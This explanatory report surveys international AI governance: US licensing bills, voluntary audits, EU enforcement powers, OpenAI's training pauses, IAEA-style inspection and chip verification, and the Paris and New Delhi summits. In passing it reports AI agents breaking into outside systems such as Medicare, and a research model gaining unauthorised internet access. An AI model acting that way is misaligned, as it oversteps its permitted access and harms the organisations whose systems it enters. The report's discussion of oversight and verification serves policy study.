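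Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman proposed in 2023. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called it a "full-on licensing regime" in *The strongest AI bills yet* and thought it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that a law should require all such companies to have them, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

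His bill relies on independent organisations to evaluate the models. The EU uses similar bodies to check medical devices, and one of them certified a French company, PIP, that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. An outside evaluator's usefulness is limited by its access and its willingness to upset the company it is checking.

Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act stronger overall, although it would not require a licence. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover the kind of agent that broke into Medicare. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. This legal power to slow AI development would go further than anything in the Bletchley notes except the pause.

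Republican Celeste Maloy, one of the bill's sponsors, said that companies building the most powerful systems "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). This is the same burden of proof discussed at roundtable 8. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and only the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

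None of these bills is law, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three newest with a Republican sponsor.

### Outside auditors and the European alternative

American companies have meanwhile accepted some outside checks voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start without them.

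An auditor can report that a company has ignored its own rules, and the company may then be too embarrassed to go ahead with a release. But unlike a licensing authority, the auditor cannot legally block the release, because the accord is voluntary.

The EU lets developers put general-purpose models on the market without prior approval, but it has legal powers over those models once they are there. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

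This follows product safety law, under which manufacturers need no licence to sell toasters but authorities can recall a dangerous one. The approach avoids delay and the need to review harmless models. It also puts the burden of proof on the Commission, whereas licensing puts it on the developer. A recall, like a kill switch, does little about weights that people have already downloaded.

### OpenAI's pauses

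Only companies have paused their work so far. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause and the changes that followed. The company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

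OpenAI also introduced safety cases, and it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews are very close to those someone suggested at Bletchley, including one for internal use, except that OpenAI runs them itself. The company has shown that it will sometimes hold a model back, as it did in September when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters.

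The second pause resembles the one in genetics because in both, researchers stopped, improved containment and resumed under stricter rules. But Berg's group published its list of suspended experiments and asked the whole field to join, and a public funding agency later took over responsibility for the rules. OpenAI stopped alone for eleven days and decided for itself when the problem was fixed. A longer pause by one company would mostly give its rivals the lead, so people who want a longer pause usually look to governments.

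In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and co-founders, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The signatories did not commit their employers to slowing down. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill written in response, would direct a federal centre to track how far AI systems can develop their successors.

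### Calls to ban superintelligence

Others want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The prohibition would in effect be a pause, with the burden of proof on those who want to lift it.

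In September 2026, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urged governments to prohibit superintelligent AI without waiting for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). On the same day, Barrett (2026) reported on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban is harder to defend than a conditional one because it would stand even if researchers solved the safety problem.

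Either kind would go well beyond Article 16(4), because it would forbid a type of system regardless of its intended use. Governments have occasionally banned a technology before it came into wide use, as in 1995, when they agreed a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. They could define those weapons exactly, and armies had other ways to fight. By contrast, there is no agreed test for superintelligence, and companies and governments expect enormous benefits from getting close to it.

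Drafters therefore choose limits on something they can count. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and below most estimates of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, so the treaty would forbid companies from repeating training runs they completed years ago. Its supporters accept this because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, and a looser cap might soon be too high. Each member government would also want to check that the others were complying.

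## An international agency with powers of inspection

In diplomacy, verification means checks by an outside body, often through inspection, that each party to an agreement is doing what it promised. The best-known such body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders and the UN Secretary-General both suggested it as a model for AI, though they did not mean quite the same thing.

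### What the IAEA does

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 and gave it two jobs. It helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming. In Zanzibar, for example, it helped wipe out the tsetse fly in the 1990s by releasing males sterilized with radiation. It also checks that nobody turns civil nuclear material into weapons.

Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expanded after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, kept the right to civil nuclear power, and had to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

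Under such an agreement, a government declares all its nuclear material and where it is. Plant operators keep accounts, and the government passes them to the agency. Inspectors then check the accounts by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and taking samples, and they leave seals and cameras behind.

The central calculation is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

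Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 89.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, which may only be measurement error. The agency worries about a loss of 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error would be 80 kg, so accounts alone cannot show whether a bomb's worth is missing, and the agency also depends on cameras and seals.

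Accounts also cover only what a government has declared. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to those inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must let inspectors into more places, sometimes at a day's notice.

The IAEA can detect violations but cannot punish them. Its board of 35 governments can find a country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. In 1992 inspectors took samples indicating that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

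### What people asked for in 2023

Two other kinds of organisation appeared repeatedly in the same proposals. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for flying and audits how well governments apply them, but does not inspect airlines. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a joint research project with no inspectors, in which governments pool money to build machines that none of them would build alone.

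In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. It would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. The power to restrict deployment goes beyond those of the IAEA, which cannot order a country to shut down a reactor.

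António Guterres said the following month that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that a new UN body might be inspired by the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC. The IAEA inspects, ICAO sets standards and the IPCC reviews science, so he left open whether the new body would have powers of inspection.

British newspapers reported in June that Rishi Sunak wanted London to host a global AI regulator modelled on the IAEA and was also interested in a research body like CERN. By late October he was publicly proposing only an expert panel.

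Academics were more careful to separate the functions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, set out four institutions that could exist independently. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify countries' regulation of AI, not individual companies. Member countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos found seven institutional models in the literature, only one of which was for enforcing standards or restrictions.

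| Proposal in 2023 | Function wanted | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders | Inspect the most advanced projects and restrict deployment | IAEA, with extra powers |
| Guterres | A new UN body, with its function left open | IAEA, ICAO or IPCC |
| Sunak, as reported | A regulator and a research body | IAEA and CERN |
| Ho and colleagues | Scientific consensus, standards and monitoring, access to AI, and safety research, in separate bodies | IPCC, ICAO and IAEA, the vaccine alliance Gavi, CERN |
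| Trager and colleagues | Certify countries' AI regulation | ICAO |

The differences matter because the jobs can conflict. A joint laboratory that built frontier models would be a poor choice to inspect its competitors. The IAEA has a mild form of this problem because it promotes nuclear power and also inspects nuclear facilities.

### What the texts offer instead

None of the texts from Bletchley to Paris proposes an agency. The Bletchley Declaration uses the phrase "existing international fora", or a close variant, four times. It allows for new forms of collaboration on research, but this does not extend to inspection.

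In Seoul, leaders said they meant to work with the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. The UK government's text of the declaration also promises support for "supervisory bodies", meaning the leaders' own national institutions, which they hoped to link in a network. On anything larger than that network, they looked forward to the report of a UN advisory body. The Paris statement calls for dialogue and better coordination.

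No record explains the omission, but lack of time would have been a problem even for supporters of such an agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency was established in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. The British had a few months to prepare the Bletchley summit, and they wanted both the United States and China to agree to the declaration.

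The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to creating a permanent institution. Article 23 sets up the Conference of the Parties, where the treaty's members could discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, propose amendments and hold public hearings.

| | IAEA | Conference of the Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A board of 35 governments and a staff of inspectors | Government representatives, with help from the Council of Europe's secretariat |
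| What governments report | Nuclear material, its location and changes in stock | What they have done to apply the treaty |
| Visits to check | Yes | None |
| Response to a breach | A report to the UN Security Council | Recommendations, and help with the "friendly settlement" of disputes |

The Conference has no fixed timetable and meets "whenever necessary", or when a majority of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers requests it. It can restrict the participation of a party that is no longer a member of the Council of Europe because it seriously violated the organisation's principles. This restriction is the closest thing to a penalty in Article 23, and its grounds are unrelated to how the party uses AI.

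The AI convention leaves supervision to the independent national bodies that Article 26 requires. Under the nuclear system, every government with a full safeguards agreement must likewise run its own accounting for nuclear material, but the IAEA then checks those accounts. The AI convention has no international body to check the national ones.

Inspection could be added later. The convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the parties can also amend the convention itself. An amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers and the acceptance of every party, so one reluctant government could block it.

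### The UN advisory body's answer

In September 2024, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report that leaders in Seoul had been waiting for. The body made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office within the UN. It considered an international agency but did not recommend one for the time being.

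Its reasons follow from the gaps it found in representation, coordination and implementation. Many countries had no part in the main initiatives, the initiatives overlapped, and promises were often not kept. An inspectorate would do little about the first two gaps. It could help with the third, but only once governments had agreed on something precise enough to inspect.

The advisers did, however, write that governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement if the risks became "more serious and more concentrated".

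That condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2024. AI agents have since broken into outside organisations' systems, and a handful of companies build the models that worry security officials most. But the advisers did not define how serious or concentrated the risks would have to be, so governments can keep saying the condition has not been met.

### Can anyone count the chips?

The comparison with the IAEA depends partly on AI having a physical input that inspectors can count. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large, specialised plant. For AI, the input usually proposed is the advanced chip. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's best ones, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

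How well this works depends heavily on where governments set the limit. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would complete some 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds). A training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold in one of the American bills, would therefore need about 29,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes.

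A run of 10^24 operations, the cap that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed, would need only about 290 chips, which would fit in one room. Fewer would be needed with newer chips. An inspectorate could plausibly keep track of larger buildings, but finding every room that could hold such a run would be much more intrusive.

Chips are also harder to account for than plutonium. Manufacturers have sold millions, mostly without any record of where each one ended up. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. The IAEA would not accept that much uncertainty in a country's plutonium accounts. China also makes its own AI chips, so controlling TSMC's output would not be enough.

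The biggest difference from plutonium comes after training, when anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them perfectly. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so counting chips could help governments control who trains the next frontier model but would do much less to contain one that had leaked.

### Would a secret site stay secret?

A big data centre is difficult to hide because it needs power lines, transformers and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. In this respect AI may be easier to watch than uranium enrichment. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and the world learned of it in 2009 because Western governments announced it.

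Inspectors would have to do more than find the data centre, however, because one used to train a dangerous model looks the same from above as one used to answer homework questions. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a cloth over a surface and find particles that show whether uranium was enriched there and to what level, but a training run leaves no comparable residue. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, although this slows it down and the connections between the sites are a clue that it is happening.

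### Who joins, and who gets inspected

Most countries joined the NPT in return for access to civil technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. An AI agency could offer access to models, computing power and expert testers. The testers might be the most attractive part. At the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, Song Haitao, a member of the UN scientific panel, said that countries in the global South lacked the capacity for technical assessment and safety auditing, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A shared inspectorate could do this work for them, since few could afford to do it alone.

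But most of these countries would be giving up very little, because they could not train a frontier model. The agency's success would depend on the United States and China, and the nuclear comparison is weakest for these two. The NPT let the strongest powers keep their weapons, and in those countries the IAEA inspects only the civil sites they volunteer. The United States and the Soviet Union sponsored the treaty together because it mainly restrained other countries. An AI agency that exempted the two leading countries would miss most of the models it was set up to inspect.

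Other weapons agreements fit better. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for thirteen years. The chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague watched both Russia and the United States destroy their declared stocks. Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran that inspectorate, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, argued for governing AI as a global risk in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). They pointed out that governments had managed such risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

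These cases show that bitter rivals can accept inspectors. But both sides had already decided that they were better off with fewer missiles, or without chemical weapons that their generals no longer much wanted. Neither Washington nor Beijing has decided that it would be better off limiting frontier AI, which both expect to make them richer and stronger.

### How inspectors might check a data centre

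Supporters of an agency have a partial answer to the technical objections. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes how governments could verify limits on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep enough information about the training to show how it produced those weights. Inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check the developer's account. They would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

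Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 10% of a company's chips had been used in a forbidden run and inspectors examined 30 chips at random, the chance of missing all the chips involved would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. This assumes that the inspectors know of every chip and that each check works. IAEA inspectors sample containers on the same principle.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checking, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and ways for employees to report violations. The layers overlap so that if a government defeats one, another might still detect the violation. The paper concluded that countries could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that much of the technology still had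 to be built or tested against people trying to cheat.

The technology has to work, and both sides have to trust it. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a hidden means of tracking or disabling them, which Nvidia denied. If an American company's chip alarms Beijing even without a monitoring agreement, the two countries would probably have to develop monitoring devices jointly, and both would need to be able to take them apart and examine them. Companies would worry too, since an inspector who could read a model's weights could steal them. Nuclear inspections raise a milder version of this concern, and the Additional Protocol lets a country shield commercially sensitive details during a visit.

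The technical case for an agency is stronger than a simple comparison of chips to plutonium suggests. Verifying the largest training runs looks feasible within some years if governments pay for the research. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for this kind of work. That summer's incidents would have been harder to catch, because counting chips does not reveal what an AI agent is doing online.

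### A dialogue in Geneva

The UN began with talks. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, co-chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The United Nations (2026) described it as a platform for all governments, as well as companies, researchers and campaign groups. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers. By comparison, 28 countries backed the Bletchley Declaration.

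Guterres set four priorities at the opening, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that he also called for a global mechanism to govern AI and said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust". Three years earlier he had been more specific and named the IAEA.

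The co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts AI's promise for development first, alongside its risks, followed by the gaps in computing power, data and skills that decide which countries benefit. Most governments can agree on these, but the harder questions remain open. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observed that governments and companies had reached no consensus about the risks, the safeguards required or who should set them.

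The Dialogue can't fairly be faulted for not carrying out inspections, since its designers wanted "an inclusive space within the UN" for deliberation, as *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) notes. A forum of 163 countries is well suited to building support for an agency, but it would be very slow to draft the agency's inspection rules.

### An organisation in Shanghai

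China has moved faster. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, according to a related item in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, expected it at that stage to start with technical and ethical guidelines and to admit any willing government.

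On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. They included China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in the city. Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he described the organisation as a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping launched in 2023.

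Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) records that the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The ministry was still talking about bringing the organisation into operation.

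The announced functions of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization are quite different from the IAEA's. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Sun and Zhou (2026) reported in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* that the first priority is to help developing countries build up their own AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. They also reported that membership would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development.

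That assurance leaves little room for inspection, because inspection is a constraint and governments disagree about whether it is necessary. China has founded an organisation that promotes the technology, as the IAEA does, but has no role in verification. This is a sensible way to attract members, and the IAEA also began mainly with promotion, since its full inspection system came only after the NPT. The Shanghai organisation could grow in the same way, but only if members that joined on a promise of few constraints later agreed to accept more.

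### New York, September 2026

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly that autumn, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public. Aguirre (2026) described the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which he heads. On the Monday, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day Guterres, in his farewell address, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

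On the Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke to the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests were more modest than the list Altman had signed in 2023, which centred on an inspectorate, and much closer to what governments might accept.

Governments have not agreed to any text that commits them to an AI agency with powers of inspection. The 38 founders of the Shanghai organisation have signed up to a body with other tasks, and the American position makes a body with inspectors unlikely for now. Even Aguirre, whose institute wants superintelligence prohibited, did not ask for one in September. He called on every country to license AI companies itself and to bar those that failed basic safety requirements from its market. Countries can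 do both without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

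## Climate and development cooperation as the model in Paris and New Delhi

The ideas that governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul mostly resembled rules for dangerous products, which require testing and block the release of products that fail. France and India, which co-chaired the next summit in February 2025, drew on climate and development policy. Development policy usually focuses on what poor countries lack, such as electricity, money or trained people.

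### A principle from development aid

The text that the AI Action Summit adopted in Paris describes the signatories' work as "in line with the Paris Pact for People and the Planet" and with the principle that countries must have ownership of their "transition strategies". The Pact is the first precedent from climate or development policy to be named in any of the texts from Bletchley onwards.

The Pact came out of a summit on development finance that France hosted in June 2023. Its premise is that no country should have to choose between fighting poverty and protecting the planet. Each government plans its own move to a cleaner economy, and richer countries and private investors help pay for it. "Ownership" is an older term from aid policy, meaning that the government receiving the money sets the priorities. In 2021, for example, France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the EU offered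 South Africa $8.5 billion to help it move away from coal, and South Africa drew up the investment plan.

The signatories did not explain what a country's "transition strategy" for AI would be. The phrase makes much clearer sense for a country that is closing coal mines, so the drafters almost certainly carried it over from the Pact.

Ownership, the principle that countries set their own priorities, suits aid because a donor in Paris rarely knows whether a district in Senegal needs a clinic or a road. It suits AI safety less well, since a model released in one country can cause harm in another. Climate negotiators faced the same difficulty because emissions also cause harm across borders. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target but must report its progress and submit a new target every five years. The AI statement leaves countries just as free to choose but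 doesn't require them to report progress or renew their commitments on a schedule.

The signatories also wanted AI to speed up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030 that include ending hunger and providing clean water. The Bletchley Declaration mentions these goals in a list of good uses for AI, but in Paris they became a main purpose of the work.

### Observatories and a shared platform

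Two of the statement's practical measures are observatories. In public policy, an observatory collects figures on one subject year after year, using the same definitions, so that people can compare countries and spot changes. The EU set one up for drugs in the 1990s, which was called an *observatoire* in French. It gathers national data on drug use and overdoses and warns governments about new substances, but it cannot ban them. An observatory supplies some of the data needed for the published research that a panel like the IPCC reviews.

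The energy observatory is the firmest promise in the statement because the International Energy Agency was ready to run it. Rich oil-importing countries founded the agency in 1974, after an oil embargo, and it has collected energy statistics ever since. Its head, Fatih Birol, said at the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April and gather data on AI's electricity needs, according to Climate Action. That month the agency estimated that data centres had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that their consumption would more than double by 2030.

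A planned network of observatories on work was vaguer, with no host or start date. It would be useful to governments, since the UN's scientific panel later reported conflicting American and Danish data on jobs.

The signatories also announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support free digital resources and help countries with data, computing power and training. Its nine founders were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The platform somewhat resembles the pooled funds of development aid, such as the vaccine alliance Gavi, though no drafter is on record as having copied them. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that Italy joined the other EU states in approving the statement but put off deciding about the platform because "there are not enough details about it".

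Current AI, a partnership to fund work of this kind, launched at the Paris summit with an initial $400 million from governments, companies and foundations. The summit statement contains no sum of money. By contrast, in 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. They met the target two years late, but poorer countries could hold them to it because the promise had a figure and a date.

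France also seems to have borrowed the format of climate diplomacy. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says France positioned the summit as AI's equivalent of the Conference of the Parties in environmental policy. This is an observer's description, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the hosts, but the two formats do have similarities. Climate conferences attract thousands of campaigners and executives, and smaller groups of countries use them to launch side deals, such as the 2021 pledge to cut methane. Paris had its own side deals on sustainability and cybersecurity. Unlike climate negotiators, who meet under a treaty, the governments in Paris had no treaty to apply.

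### Three sentences on safety

Only one paragraph of the statement, less than a tenth of its length, is about safety. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

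Social media companies use the term "trust and safety" for the departments that remove scams and abuse. Information integrity, which roughly means keeping public information free of falsehood and manipulation, is part of the same work. Threats to it are the only specific risk the paragraph mentions. The paragraph omits weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, as well as the shared risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

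### What changed between the drafts

The safety paragraph had its final wording by 30 January. Transformer's *Leaked*, published the week before the summit, reproduces a draft of that date in which the paragraph is identical to the adopted version. The same wording appears in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy circulated to EU governments on 7 February. The paragraph did not change after critics attacked the leaked version in public. American negotiators therefore cannot have won this wording as a concession during the summit, although Donald Trump had already been president for ten days when the leaked draft was written.

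The copies differ mainly in one sentence about governance. In the EU's copy, the participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In both the leaked draft and the final text, they take note of discussions in international forums. Either the negotiators added the mapping sentence and later removed it, or the EU was working from a separate version of the draft.

The mapping did exist. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of the summit's governance group, describes seven months of work by 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. They looked for points of consensus on which to base a "cartography" of the field, covering topics from technical standards to safety frameworks. Leaders did not endorse this mapping in their own statement.

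The climate and development passages had also been more ambitious in earlier drafts. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported that successive drafts scaled back the text on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance, and gave the UN more prominence at the expense of the OECD. A companion document, the Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), quotes an opening probably taken from one of these earlier drafts. In it, the participants aim "to close all digital divides", whereas in the final text they aim to bridge digital divides. They also refer to countries' need "to pursue diverse transition paths", which brings the text even closer to climate policy.

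### How many signed

Reports differ on the number of signatories. The list attached to the adopted text has 60: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Canadian government's copy and the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), have the same total.

An earlier release from the Élysée, the French president's office, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered entries. They include UNESCO, the university Sciences Po, the company Hugging Face and 57 countries, one of which, Estonia, is listed twice. The later list adds Cambodia.

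The next day, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gave the highest figure, 61 countries, and attributed it to the Élysée. The extra three may be late additions, since French officials had told Reuters that more countries might sign. The United States and the United Kingdom are on none of these lists.

### Why Britain did not sign

The British government explained its reasons five months later in a letter from a minister to a member of the House of Lords. Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain "agreed with much of the Leaders' Declaration". But the government felt the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Britain had signed the side agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not objecting to the climate agenda as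 such.

That day, a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that the prime minister's office also said the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security" and denied that Britain was following the United States.

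Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was unconvinced, finding it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider refusing to sign if the Americans refused.

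The official reasons fit the text, which has almost nothing on security. Its sentence on governance forums also has almost no practical content. The reasons are consistent with Britain's decision three days later to rename its institute and turn it towards security, but less so with what Britain did a year later in New Delhi.

### Why America did not sign

The United States gave no formal reason, but Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit came closest to one. He said he was there to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and wanted a set of international rules that fosters the technology "rather than strangles it".

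Vance did not discuss the wording of the statement, which would not have regulated anyone. The parts borrowed from climate and development cooperation were probably more of an obstacle than the paragraph on safety. Vance complained that friendly countries were "chasing reliable power out of their nations" while AI needed more of it. Trump had ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office, and in March 2025 his administration told the UN that it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals. The statement had those goals as a purpose and the word "sustainable" in its title, so it was a poor fit for that government regardless of its content on AI.

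Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons, as the Law Gazette noted at the time. Britain wanted the text to address security more fully, while the United States wanted governments to do less overall.

### Commons, charters and playbooks

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Its declaration, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has the support of 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor farming regions. The text is unlikely to demand much of anyone, because its endorsers include the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as adversaries such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

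The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration. The governments took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources, and a Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI across regions. They also noted a playbook on training workers and another on AI infrastructure.

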